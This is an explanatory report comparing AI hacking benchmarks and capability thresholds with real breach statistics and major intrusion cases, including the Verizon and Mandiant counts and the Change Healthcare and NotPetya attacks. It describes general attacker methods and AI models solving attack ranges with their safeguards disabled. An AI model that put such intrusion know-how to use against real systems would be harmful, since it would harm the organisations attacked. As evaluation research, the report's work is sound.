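# AI hacking benchmarks compared with how real break-ins happen

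## The question and the terms it needs

AI hacking benchmarks test how well an AI model can attack computer systems. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, run such tests on their own models, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run others. The results matter because developers have promised to add safeguards or hold a model back if it reaches certain published levels of hacking ability. Much of the testing measures whether a model can find flaws in software and whether it can write code that takes advantage of them.

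Critics of this arrangement say that most real intrusions use simpler methods. Intruders log in with a stolen password, talk an employee into helping, or exploit an old flaw or insecure setting that the victim never fixed. AI agents (models that work through many steps on their own, using ordinary software tools) might make those attacks much easier to repeat. A model could then contribute to a great deal of harm without scoring high enough on the tests to trigger a safeguard.

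### From first entry to ransom

In May 2025 a Nevada state employee downloaded a fake version of a system administration tool that IT staff often use. It installed a backdoor, a hidden way in for the attacker. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Nevada ransomware attack started months before it was discovered, per report*, officials noticed only months later. By then the state had been hit by ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. The state spent about $211,000 on overtime wages, and its insurance paid another $1.3 million for contractors.

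The download was the *initial access vector*, the way an intruder first gets in. Typically the intruder then explores the network, gathers more passwords, moves from machine to machine and copies out whatever looks valuable before encrypting anything. Security teams describe these stages with *MITRE ATT&CK*, a public catalogue of attackers' observed behaviour. As Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper, the catalogue separates tactics, which are goals such as initial access or exfiltration (getting data out), from techniques, which are the means to those goals, such as an email with a malicious attachment. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) lists fourteen tactics, including initial access.

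Whether a case like Nevada's is a *breach* depends on what happened to the data. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual count of real cases by the American telecoms company, defines an *incident* as any event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information. A breach is an incident in which investigators have confirmed that data reached someone not entitled to it. A ransomware attack that locks files is therefore an incident, and it becomes a breach once there is proof that the files also left the network.

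Nevada's intruder got in by deception. Others use an *exploit*, which is code or input that uses a software flaw to make a system do what its owner did not intend. A flaw that attackers exploit before a fix exists is a *zero-day*. A *known flaw* is already public, usually with a fix, and the attacker hopes the victim has not installed the fix. *Credential abuse* means entering with a valid password, key or token that the intruder stole, bought or guessed. A *misconfiguration* is a setting that leaves a system open even though its software has no flaw. AISI found one in its own cloud environment that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Deception includes *phishing*, in which a message lures someone into opening a file or giving up a password, and *pretexting*, in which the attacker builds a trusted relationship around an invented story, often by phone.

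The *base rate* of each of these kinds of attack is how often it occurs in a stated population of real cases. Verizon's latest figures complicate the critics' picture because exploited flaws have overtaken credential abuse as the most common way in, at 31% of breaches compared with 13%.

### What the tests and thresholds are for

A *capture-the-flag task* (CTF) is a hacking puzzle. Evaluators hide a string of characters, the flag, inside a vulnerable system, and a model solves the puzzle by returning that string. A program can check the answers, so evaluators can run many attempts and compare models. CTFs are good for isolating a skill, such as breaking a weak cipher or taking over a web application. Some tests are narrower. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, includes ExploitBench, in which the model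 is given a flaw and has to develop a complete exploit for it.

Researchers disagree about how much a CTF score reveals about real attacks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defends well-chosen CTFs as a useful proxy, because some contain real published flaws and a series of them can imitate the steps of a longer attack. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the large American developers, is more cautious. It notes that a model in a CTF has an explicit goal, whereas a real attacker works under more ambiguous conditions, and that the model may have seen the published solution during training.

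A *cyber range* is a simulated network of several machines in which a model can attempt a whole attack. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute moved to ranges because public CTFs were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly. One of its ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

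Ranges are closer to real intrusions than puzzles are, but AISI's ranges leave out an important step. Their attack chains begin after the attacker has gained access to the network, so they don't test the step that figures like Verizon's 31% and 13% describe. The ranges of early 2026 also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI's later *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) concerns a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to compromise. The two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run.

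CTFs and ranges measure what a model can do by itself. *Uplift* is how much more an attacker can do with AI than without it. Researchers measure it in trials where one group of people works with the model and another works with ordinary resources such as a search engine. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, which lets more people mount sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which increases the scale and speed of attacks. A criminal who already knows how to write a phishing email gains little capability uplift from a chatbot but possibly a lot of throughput uplift.

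A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability at which a developer or a law requires added safeguards. A risk threshold instead limits the likelihood or severity of harm, which is closer to what people care about, but the Frontier Model Forum considers it hard to apply reliably because estimates of future risk are so uncertain. Capability thresholds have become the usual choice for cyber risk. According to the Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), developers' frameworks typically focus on a narrow set of severe and irreversible risks. In cybersecurity, nearly every member company treats the discovery of zero-days as a major marker.

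### Three claims in one complaint

The complaint that AI hacking tests are lopsided contains three claims, and evidence for one of them does not settle the others:

1. The mix of tasks in the tests differs from the mix of methods in real intrusions.
2. That difference makes the tests a poor guide to risk.
3. Thresholds built on the tests miss cheap attacks at scale.

The claim about the mix can be checked by counting, but breach statistics and benchmarks may count different things. Breach statistics usually sort cases by how the intruder got in. A benchmark may sort its tasks by skill, and one intrusion can require dozens of skills after the intruder is inside. So if half the tasks in a benchmark involved exploits while a third of breaches began with one, that alone would not show that the benchmark had too many exploit tasks. The comparison would have to cover the same stage of the attack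 in both.

Even if benchmarks and real break-ins involve different mixes of attacks, the tests could still be a good guide to risk if abilities are correlated, so that a model that writes exploits well is also good at spotting a password left in a public file. There is a little evidence that strong models can carry out simple attacks too. Over the summer of 2026, models from several developers reached real systems during security tests, and Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of them got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. That does not show that exploit scores predict how well a *weaker* model handles simple attacks, which is the case the critics worry about. AISI says that one of its own measures, an estimate of how long a task a model can complete reliably, holds only for tasks similar to those in its "narrow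 cyber suite".

The tests could also be a poor guide even if the mix were perfect. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that ability is only part of risk, and that the tests leave out whether attackers will adopt a capability and how much damage it would do.

The claim about thresholds depends on the wording of developers' documents as well as on their tests. A developer with unbalanced tests could still word its threshold to cover mass fraud, or could watch for cheap attacks through its records of misuse. Another developer could have a balanced benchmark but set its threshold so high that only very large attacks count. The Frontier Model Forum lists as an open question how to treat uplift that accumulates across many novices, compared with uplift that lets one actor carry out a large attack.

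This part of the complaint has become more pressing in the past month. At the start of November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents from old weaknesses that AI can exploit at scale, while experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly found flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available attack software combined with cheap models, and said none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

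### Exploits and skill

Whether an attack uses an exploit is separate from whether it is sophisticated, and all four combinations occur. People arguing about the tests often assume that an attack is sophisticated if it uses an exploit and crude if it doesn't.

| | Takes great skill | Takes little skill |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses an exploit** | Finding a zero-day in well-defended software | Reusing a published exploit on a machine that nobody has updated |
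| **Uses no exploit** | Winning an employee's trust over weeks under a false identity | Logging in with a bought password |

The method an intruder used is weak evidence of how capable the intruder was. Rodriguez and colleagues list sophisticated social engineering (deceiving people), along with vulnerability research and exploit development, among the stages whose difficulty has kept complex attacks in the hands of well-resourced groups. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda note that phishing, a form of social engineering, attracts everyone from opportunistic criminals to state-backed hackers. Highly capable attackers will also often choose an easy way in if there is one, as the models that reused exposed credentials did.

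Using these terms interchangeably hides gaps in both directions. A benchmark full of known flaws tests exploits, but some of its tasks may correspond to attacks that a beginner could carry out. A threshold for "sophisticated" attacks might cover a long and careful deception but leave out mass reuse of published exploits. Cost is also separate from skill. Patient deception has been expensive because it takes up a skilled person's time, but if an agent can keep up a thousand such conversations at once, the attack is no longer expensive, even though it still requires skill.

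### Too much weight for what purpose?

Exploits are *overweight* if they make up more of a test than they should, and how much they should make up depends on what the test is for.

One purpose of a benchmark is to find the limit of a model's ability. Evaluators then want hard tasks, and they give the model good tools and plenty of computing time. How common an attack is hardly matters. If every leading model can log in with a stolen password, a hundred such tasks will not distinguish one model from another, however many real breaches begin that way. AISI said it built defended ranges because environments without defences would soon be too easy to separate the strongest models. For this purpose, a test with many difficult exploits may be weighted about right, although it should also include very difficult deceptions.

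The other purpose is to estimate expected harm, and here frequency is part of the calculation. In its simplest form, for each kind of attack,

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × loss per success,

and the total is the sum over all kinds of attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* works with factors of this sort, including the number of attempts per actor per year and the chance of success at the various steps of an attack.

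An example with invented numbers shows how much the two purposes can differ. Criminals try an advanced attack ten times a year, with a 10% chance of success and a loss of $50 million per success, so the expected harm is $50 million a year. They also try a simple attack a million times a year, with a success rate of one in a thousand and a loss of $50,000 per success, which comes to the same total. If cheap agents double the number of simple attempts and change nothing else, expected harm rises by another $50 million a year. No test of highest ability would detect that increase, because no model has gained a new ability.

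A model should be judged by the harm that AI *adds*, so a test of expected harm should not simply copy the breach statistics. It should give little space to a common attack that AI makes neither easier nor more successful, and may need to give a lot to a rare one that AI makes easy. Rodriguez and colleagues chose the attack patterns for their benchmark along these lines, by how prevalent each pattern is, how severe its effects are and how much AI could help attackers carry it out.

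## How break-ins begin and which ones cost most

Estimating expected harm requires knowing how often each kind of attack succeeds in practice and how much it costs when it does. No benchmark can supply either figure. For frequency, most people start with Verizon's annual report. For years, its figures supported critics of exploit-heavy testing because the most common way in was the abuse of login credentials.

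That premise is now out of date. In the 2026 edition of Verizon's breach report, 31% of breaches began with exploited flaws and 13% with credential abuse. Another 16% began with phishing and 6% with pretexting. The new ranking also has weaknesses, though, and it covers only the first step of an attack.

### How Verizon counts breaches

Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report draws on more than 31,000 incidents, including more than 22,000 breaches, in 145 countries. The cases come from Verizon's own investigations and from almost a hundred organisations, including police forces, forensic firms, law firms and cyber insurers. Verizon's staff convert every record into a common format that notes who acted, what they did, what they affected and what harm followed.

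Verizon's chart of entry routes excludes breaches that employees caused by mistake or by abusing their own access. It classifies each remaining breach by the earliest action that investigators could determine. If an intruder phones a help desk, poses as an employee and gets a password reset, the breach now counts as pretexting, even though the intruder then logs in with a valid password.

The four named routes add up to 66%. The other third contains rarer routes and probably many cases in which nobody worked out the first step, because Verizon can't have dropped many cases for being poorly documented. Subtracting about 2,500 cases of error and misuse from 22,625 breaches leaves roughly 20,100, and the chart covers 20,023. If half of that third were unexplained break-ins, exploited flaws would account for about 37% of the explained ones.

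Verizon acknowledges that this is a convenience sample and doesn't claim that it represents all breaches. Its margin of error, 0.9 percentage points at best, covers only random sampling error. It doesn't account for how cases are selected. A case enters the sample only if the attack succeeds, somebody notices it, and a contributor hears about it.

For this edition, Verizon expanded its bulk collection of data on large extortion and espionage campaigns and on ransomware groups' activity, which affects how the 31% should be read. Verizon acknowledges that a very common type of breach, ransomware in particular, may be over-represented because so many samples are available. If one group uses one flaw to breach 300 companies, the dataset gains 300 breaches. The 31% is therefore a share of victims, and is a poor guide to how many attackers can write an exploit or how many different flaws they used.

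Ransomware groups' public lists of victims are also unreliable. The groups repost old breaches, claim other gangs' victims and invent some entries. Verizon compared these lists with payments into the groups' known cryptocurrency wallets. For the median group, only about 9% of the listed victims appeared to have paid, whereas 31% of victims paid in the ransomware cases that Verizon's contributors recorded. Verizon suspects that invented entries account for a significant part of the gap.

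### From the 2024 edition to the 2026 one

Exploited flaws were the first step in about 14% of breaches in the 2024 edition of Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR), 20% in 2025 and 31% in 2026. Credential abuse fell from 22% to 13% between the last two editions. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that the 2026 edition was the first in the report's 19 years in which stolen credentials were not the most common first step.

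Part of the fall in credential abuse comes from a change in categories. Verizon added pretexting to its list of entry routes this year because several prominent ransomware attacks had begun with a phone call or chat message from an impostor. Some of those cases would previously have counted as credential abuse. Under the old categories, credential abuse would have been 16%, so the change accounts for three of the nine points it lost. Exploited flaws would still have been almost twice as common.

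Phishing, credential abuse and pretexting need no software flaw, and together they start 35% of break-ins, slightly more than exploited flaws do. On these figures, the critics can say that deception and stolen passwords start at least as many break-ins as exploits do, but not that most break-ins start with a stolen password.

Older numbers need more care. People often quote a figure of about 38% for credentials from the 2024 edition, and next to this year's 13% it suggests that password theft has collapsed. The two figures probably don't measure the same thing. Verizon publishes several credential figures every year, and they differ widely:

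- In the 2025 edition, credential abuse was the first step in 22% of breaches, but it reached 32% in a chart of the human element in breaches that DomainTools reproduced.
- When the 2024 edition came out, its co-author David Hylender said that stolen credentials had been present in about a third of breaches over ten years, according to ASIS's *Verizon DBIR Compromised*.
- In the 2026 edition, credential abuse was the first step in 13% of breaches but occurred at some stage in 39%.

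Its size makes the 38% figure look much more like a count of how often something was present in a break-in than a count of how often it was the first step. That isn't conclusive, but it is reason enough not to treat 38%, 22% and 13% as a trend.

Another limit is that the incidents took place between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025, before AI models became much better at finding flaws in 2026. Help Net Security argues that AI-assisted flaw-hunting therefore can't be the main reason for the rise, and blames slow patching instead. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* concludes that later editions could show an even higher share. Nobody can check that against Verizon's own data until the 2027 edition.

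The ways breaches begin also vary widely by industry and region. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that exploited flaws began 42% of breaches in retail and 40% in public administration, but only 20% in healthcare. In finance the main routes are nearly level, at 22% for exploited flaws, 20% for phishing and 15% for credential abuse. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, exploited flaws began 47% of breaches and credential abuse only 6%, compared with 25% for credential abuse in Asia and the Pacific. A test designer who wanted to copy the real mix of attacks would therefore have to choose which industry or region to copy.

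### Passwords after the intruder is inside

Counting only the first step of a break-in understates the role of stolen passwords. When Verizon counts the actions attackers took at any point in a breach, the use of stolen credentials appears in 36% of breaches, nearly three times its share as a first step. Exploited flaws appear in 32%, up from 31% as a first step. (The 39% above comes from a slightly different set of cases.) Intruders mostly use exploits to get in, but they use passwords both to get in and to reach other systems once inside.

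About 60% of all breaches fall into what Verizon calls System Intrusion, its category for the more complex break-ins. Stolen credentials and exploited flaws each appear in 39% of those cases, and ransomware appears in 77%.

Once inside, an intruder usually starts with an ordinary user's rights and needs an administrator's. In a smaller set of incidents that contributors had described in enough detail to follow this step, Verizon found that intruders exploited a flaw to raise their privileges in 9% of cases. The report also says that 83% did not involve an exploit, a figure repeated in the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. The two figures are inconsistent, since 9% would leave 91%, but either way more than four in five of these intrusions did not involve an exploit at this step. Intruders usually copied passwords from a machine's memory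 or used accounts that had more rights than necessary. In mapped company networks, 16% of organisations were so exposed that an intruder with a low-level account had at least an 80% chance of taking over a key administrator account or system.

Some ransomware groups buy stolen access from *initial access brokers*, criminals who break into networks and sell the way in. In the offers that Verizon examined, an ordinary account typically cost about $700 and an administrator's about $1,300. The most common offer, at 44%, was a connection through a VPN, the encrypted link that lets staff work from outside. Purchased access can itself come from an exploit, so the categories overlap. Some brokers were selling access through well-known holes in Microsoft's email server two or three years after the holes became public.

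Verizon also reports a link between leaked passwords and ransomware, but it is weaker than it first appears. Among ransomware victims whose credentials had leaked within the year, half had a leak in the 95 days before the attack became public. But the median small organisation in the same data had seven leaks in a year, or about one every 52 days if evenly spread, so almost any date would have a leak shortly before it. Some of the leaks that preceded attacks surely did let the attackers in, but the timing alone can't show how many.

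### What other investigators find

Exploits also led in the best-known other count, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which covers targeted attacks Mandiant investigated during 2025. Mandiant is Google's incident-response business, which companies call in after a serious intrusion. Exploits accounted for 32% of the cases in which investigators could identify a way in. Voice phishing, in which the attacker talks to the victim by phone, came next among the named routes with 11%, and stolen credentials accounted for 9%.

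Mandiant's cases in cloud services look completely different. According to SecurityWeek, voice phishing led with 23% and exploits had only 6%.

| First step | Verizon | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaw | 31% | 32% | 6% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% | 16% |
| Phishing (Mandiant: email only) | 16% | 6% | 15% |
| Pretexting or voice phishing | 6% | 11% | 23% |
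| Compromise of a third party | not a separate route | 5% | 17% |
| Insider | left out | 6% | 14% |
| Earlier break-in by another group | not a separate route | 10% | not given |

The figures for exploits, 31% and 32%, are close partly by luck, because the two organisations calculate them from different sets of breaches. Verizon includes nearly all breaches other than error and misuse, whereas Mandiant leaves out every case whose entry route it couldn't identify. Mandiant's clients can also afford a specialist investigation, and they were most often in technology, finance, professional services and healthcare.

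Still, exploits have led Mandiant's count for six years running, and their share has barely changed since 2024, when it was 33%, while Verizon's figure has risen by half. A sudden shift to exploits everywhere should have raised Mandiant's share too. More likely, exploits had long been the main way into the kind of organisation that hires Mandiant, and Verizon's broader sample has moved towards the same pattern, partly through a real change and partly through its new bulk data. Either way, only some datasets ever showed stolen passwords as the most common way in.

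Verizon and Mandiant differ on deception mostly because they label it differently. Verizon has far more phishing than Mandiant and less pretexting, but the two categories together come to 22% for Verizon and 17% for Mandiant. Mandiant also changed its categories this year to separate live conversation from messages sent in bulk. It reports that email phishing fell from 22% of cases in 2022 to 6% in 2025, while calls and chats grew. One group it tracks called help desks, posed as employees and asked for new passwords and new login devices. Another persuaded staff to approve a doctored version of a business application, which gave the group access to the company's data.

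These calls may succeed more often than emails, but the evidence is weaker than headlines about the Verizon report suggest. In simulated attacks, people fell for about 2% of the phone-based attempts and 1.4% of the emails, which is the source of the widely repeated "40% higher" figure. Verizon's data included only 35 campaigns by phone or text, compared with more than 8,000 by email.

Mandiant's 10% figure for earlier break-ins covers cases where one group gets in and passes the access to another, sometimes in less than 30 seconds. The second group doesn't need an exploit or a password, but the figure doesn't show how the first group got in.

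A single campaign can also fall under more than one heading. In 2025 intruders obtained login tokens from Salesloft Drift, a sales chat tool, and used them to take data that Drift's customers kept with Salesforce, the business software company. For those customers this was a third-party compromise, but for Salesforce it was credential abuse, because the intruders used valid tokens. The theft can be explained without a flaw in Salesforce's software. Cases like this help explain the pattern in the cloud column, because a cloud company maintains its own software and customers mainly control their accounts, their settings and the outside tools they connect.

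### Where misconfiguration goes

Careless settings are one of the critics' main examples of a simple way in, but neither count lists them separately. Verizon classes misconfiguration as an error, and the entry-route chart leaves errors out. Misconfiguration accounts for 13% of breaches caused by error, compared with 61% for sending data to the wrong person. That 13% is roughly 230 breaches, or about 1% of the total.

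Verizon's 1% figure for bad settings is a poor measure of how many break-ins they cause. The category covers cases such as a database that someone put on the internet without access controls. Security researchers find most of these, and it is usually unknown whether an attacker found them first. When an intruder does exploit a bad setting, the case tends to be counted in another category. For example, if a company never turned on multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and someone logs in with a stolen password, the case will appear under credential abuse. Mandiant counts passwords that attackers collected from databases and code repositories left open by accident as stolen credentials. It counts something as an exploit only if the flaw has an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which a bad setting doesn't have.

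Misconfiguration rarely appears in the counts of first steps, although it contributes to many of them. Verizon found that many of the publicised cloud breaches at suppliers in 2025 resulted from missing multifactor authentication, credentials not replaced in time, or accounts with excessive rights. In a separate survey of cloud accounts, 37% of organisations had an administrator account on a major type of cloud service with multifactor authentication switched off. The survey measures exposure, and no one has converted its figures into a share of break-ins. The critics are probably right that careless settings matter a great deal, but the breach statistics don't show how much.

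### Counting money instead of cases

Verizon's total counts each breach once, whether it exposes one mailbox or stops a car factory. Weighting breaches by loss would be better for judging risk, but the loss data are much worse than the case counts.

The FBI's *Internet Crime Report 2024*, which compiles complaints from the public, put reported losses for that year at $16.6 billion. Investment fraud made up about $6.6 billion of that total. Another $2.8 billion came from *business email compromise*, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier and persuades a company to send money to the wrong account. Victims reported only about $12.5 million in ransomware losses, less than a thousandth of the total.

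The FBI's ransomware figure is close to meaningless as a measure of harm. The FBI warns that it leaves out lost business, time, wages, files, equipment and the cost of outside help, and that many victims report no loss at all. In the same year, one ransomware attack on the American payments company Change Healthcare cost its owner about $3 billion, some 240 times the FBI's total for all ransomware. So these numbers don't settle the argument for the critics, even though reported fraud losses are far larger than hacking losses and most fraud requires no exploit.

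The FBI's categories also describe the type of crime rather than how it began. Some business email compromise starts with a stolen mailbox password, some with a phishing message, and some with just a convincing email address, so the billions in losses can't be divided among Verizon's entry routes. The two sources cover largely different victims, too. Many of the FBI's complaints come from individuals, whereas Verizon excludes attacks on individuals unless an organisation was also harmed.

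Ransom payments are easier to measure, but they are a small part of the cost. The median payment in Verizon's data was $139,875, down from $150,000, and 69% of victims didn't pay. Business interruption costs more. After ransomware hit the British retailer Marks & Spencer in April 2025, the company lost online sales, stock tracking and electronic monitoring of its refrigerators for weeks, at an estimated cost of £300 million. Mandiant reports that ransomware groups now deliberately target backups, login systems and the software that manages virtual machines, so that victims can't recover on their own. This damage happens after entry, and how the intruder got in has little effect on it.

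### Did the most expensive attacks need advanced exploits?

No dataset ranks attacks by both cost and entry route, so the evidence comes from individual cases. Four very expensive attacks had no single entry route in common. Their costs aren't strictly comparable, because some are one company's expenses and others are estimates for a whole economy.

The critics' best example is the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the American health system. When ransomware shut the company down that February, pharmacies and hospitals across the country couldn't bill insurers. Andrew Witty, then chief executive of its owner UnitedHealth, told Congress that the criminals had used stolen credentials to enter a remote-access portal that didn't have multifactor authentication. They needed no exploit, and multifactor authentication, a standard setting, would probably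 have stopped them. The attack cost UnitedHealth $3 billion, far more than the $22 million ransom it paid.

In the 2017 NotPetya attack, Russian military hackers tampered with an update to Ukrainian accounting software, which gave them access to every customer that installed it. The malware then spread through company networks by itself and destroyed data. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that a White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion. The malware spread partly by using an advanced exploit for a flaw in Windows. The US National Security Agency had developed the exploit, and unknown people had leaked it. The malware also collected passwords from infected machines and used them on others, which let it reach computers that no longer had the flaw.

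NotPetya's exploit was advanced in the sense that building it had taken great skill, but the attackers got it for free, and Microsoft had published a fix three months before the attack. Under this report's definitions, it exploited a known flaw. The tampered update was the harder part of the attack, and it belongs in neither the exploit column nor the password column.

**Jaguar Land Rover (2025).** Verizon calls the attack on the carmaker the most economically damaging in British history. It stopped production for five weeks, affected about 5,000 organisations and caused an estimated loss of £1.9 billion. The British government provided loans to support the company and its suppliers. Verizon doesn't say how the attackers got in, so the case isn't evidence for either side. It does show how much the cost can depend on the victim's place in the economy. The same intrusion at a company with few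 suppliers would have cost far less, whatever the entry route.

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (The Record, November 2026) reports that the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Binance's own investigation, which Futurism covered the same month, described months of groundwork that included fake job interviews and the takeover of an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element, and that the other steps didn't require AI. The public account gives no prominent role to an advanced software exploit, but deceiving a well-defended company for months takes a great deal of skill. A test made up only of exploits, whether simple or advanced, would miss most of what is known about this attack.

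There is no public evidence that the attackers in any of these four cases had to develop a new exploit of their own. This gives the critics some support, but it is limited. The cases were chosen because they are famous and began in different ways, so they can't show what share of break-ins require a new exploit. In one case, it isn't known how the attackers got in.

Famous cases are also a sample biased in the critics' favour. A shutdown at one large company produces a single large loss figure that journalists can report, while a new exploit tends to spread its damage over many victims. In the summer of 2025, attackers used a flaw in Oracle's business software against multiple organisations. Mandiant found signs of attempts in July and successful entry in August, possibly before a fix existed, and the extortion emails followed in September. The victims' losses would have to be added up company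 by company, so the campaign has no single figure to compare with Jaguar Land Rover's.

Zero-days also featured prominently in Mandiant's investigations. The three flaws it encountered most often in 2025 were all zero-days in widely used business servers, made by SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. But the skill needed to exploit a zero-day can fall quickly. At least four groups probably used the SAP flaw before SAP issued a fix in April 2025, and six more used it afterwards, when they no longer had to discover anything. A breach count would put all of these groups under the same heading, as an exploited flaw.

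## How many software flaws are ever exploited

AI models now find software flaws much faster than people used to, and exploited flaws begin nearly a third of the breaches in Verizon's data. More discoveries won't necessarily bring more break-ins, though, because most flaws are never used in an attack. When a flaw does cause harm, usually someone has found it, the software's maker has published it along with a fix, someone has written a working exploit, and an attacker has used that exploit on a victim who hasn't installed the fix. With a zero-day, the attack comes before the fix.

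### From publication to attack

Software makers and researchers publish flaws in a shared catalogue, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives each flaw a number. The 2026 count kept by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, passed 100,000 on 13 November. Another counter, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026).

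VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge in reported software flaws to AI-assisted searching, but part of it comes from changes in how flaws are recorded. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also lists cleared backlogs and a growing number of advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, more organisations can now issue CVE numbers.

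The drop-off is easiest to see for 2025 because that year is complete. VulnCheck (2026) tracked exploit code for 10,480 of that year's flaws. It also added 884 flaws to its list of those attackers had used, and about 420 of them (47.7%) had 2025 CVE numbers.

| Flaws from 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 48,150 | 100% |
| Someone wrote exploit code | 10,480 | 22% |
| Attackers used the flaw by the end of the year | about 420 | 0.9% |

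The figure in the middle row is partly inflated, because much of the AI-generated exploit code didn't work or was fake. It also leaves out exploits that attackers keep to themselves. About a third of the 2025 flaws that VulnCheck linked to ransomware still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

### A constant share of a growing total

The most quoted figure for 2026 is that attackers exploit 1.4% of flaws. It comes from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), which divides the 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation between January and June by the number of flaws published in those months. The share peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023.

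This ratio does not measure the chance that attackers will ever use a newly published flaw, because the 495 include flaws from earlier years and attackers may still use many of this year's. Zero Day Clock does not calculate such a ratio because wider access to CVE numbers inflates only the published total.

Even taken at face value, a steady share isn't reassuring:

exploited flaws = published flaws × exploited share.

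The number of exploited flaws has risen, but more slowly than the number of published flaws. VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its list of exploited flaws in 2025 and 1,363 in 2026 up to mid-November, an increase of 54% with six weeks of the year left. Published flaws roughly doubled on CVE.ICU's count, and the share exploited fell from about 1.8% to 1.4%. If that share had stayed the same, the number of exploited flaws would have doubled too, and it would have stayed flat only if the share had halved.

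Much of that rise appears to be recent. If VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list in the first half of the year, it added about 870 in the next four and a half months, so the rate rose from roughly 80 a month to more than 190. This would fit the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen since September. But VulnCheck may also have added a batch of older cases, which would produce the same jump, so the monthly figures are only suggestive.

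Two shorter lists have grown as well. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of known exploited flaws that federal agencies must fix. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions by 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that Google's threat researchers saw attackers exploit an average of 18 flaws a month from January to August, up from 10.5 a month in 2025. All three lists grew by less than the total number of published flaws did.

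More exploited flaws do not necessarily mean more break-ins. An intruder needs only one way into a network, so a second or third usable flaw in the same software may add few break-ins. A single flaw can also lead to hundreds of breaches. These lists count flaws, not victims, and their contents depend on who is looking for exploited flaws. A third of the flaws in VulnCheck's list for early 2026 were in systems for managing websites, mostly in WordPress plugins. Garrity links the list's growth since 2024 to security companies that began assigning identification numbers to many more plugin flaws.

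### How fast attackers and defenders move

In the first half of 2026, 23% of the newly exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list showed evidence of attack on or before the day they were published, down from 29% in 2025. The median time from publication to exploitation for the whole list fell from 120 days to 80.

CISA's list suggests slower exploitation. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, found a median of 272 days between a flaw's publication and its listing by CISA. Of the 1,656 flaws studied, 13% were listed by publication day and 47% more than a year after it. These figures probably overstate the time to the first attack, which may have come much earlier than the listing.

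Other figures are far shorter:

- CrowdStrike, a security company, found that 88% of attacks using public demonstration code began within 48 hours of the code's release, according to KIberblick.
- Rapid7, another security company, found that 71% of exploitation started within a week of disclosure, which Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reported in October.
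- Alexander Leslie of the security firm Recorded Future put the average time to exploit a flaw at 24 hours in 2026, down from 72 hours in 2025, in Carrier Management (2026).

These numbers can all be right, because they describe different things. VulnCheck's median gives every flaw equal weight, including an obscure one that nobody attacked for years. CrowdStrike's figure covers only attacks that used public code, which are bound to be quick. An organisation that runs popular software should plan around the shorter times. But VulnCheck's data don't show a general rush to exploit new flaws. Attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024.

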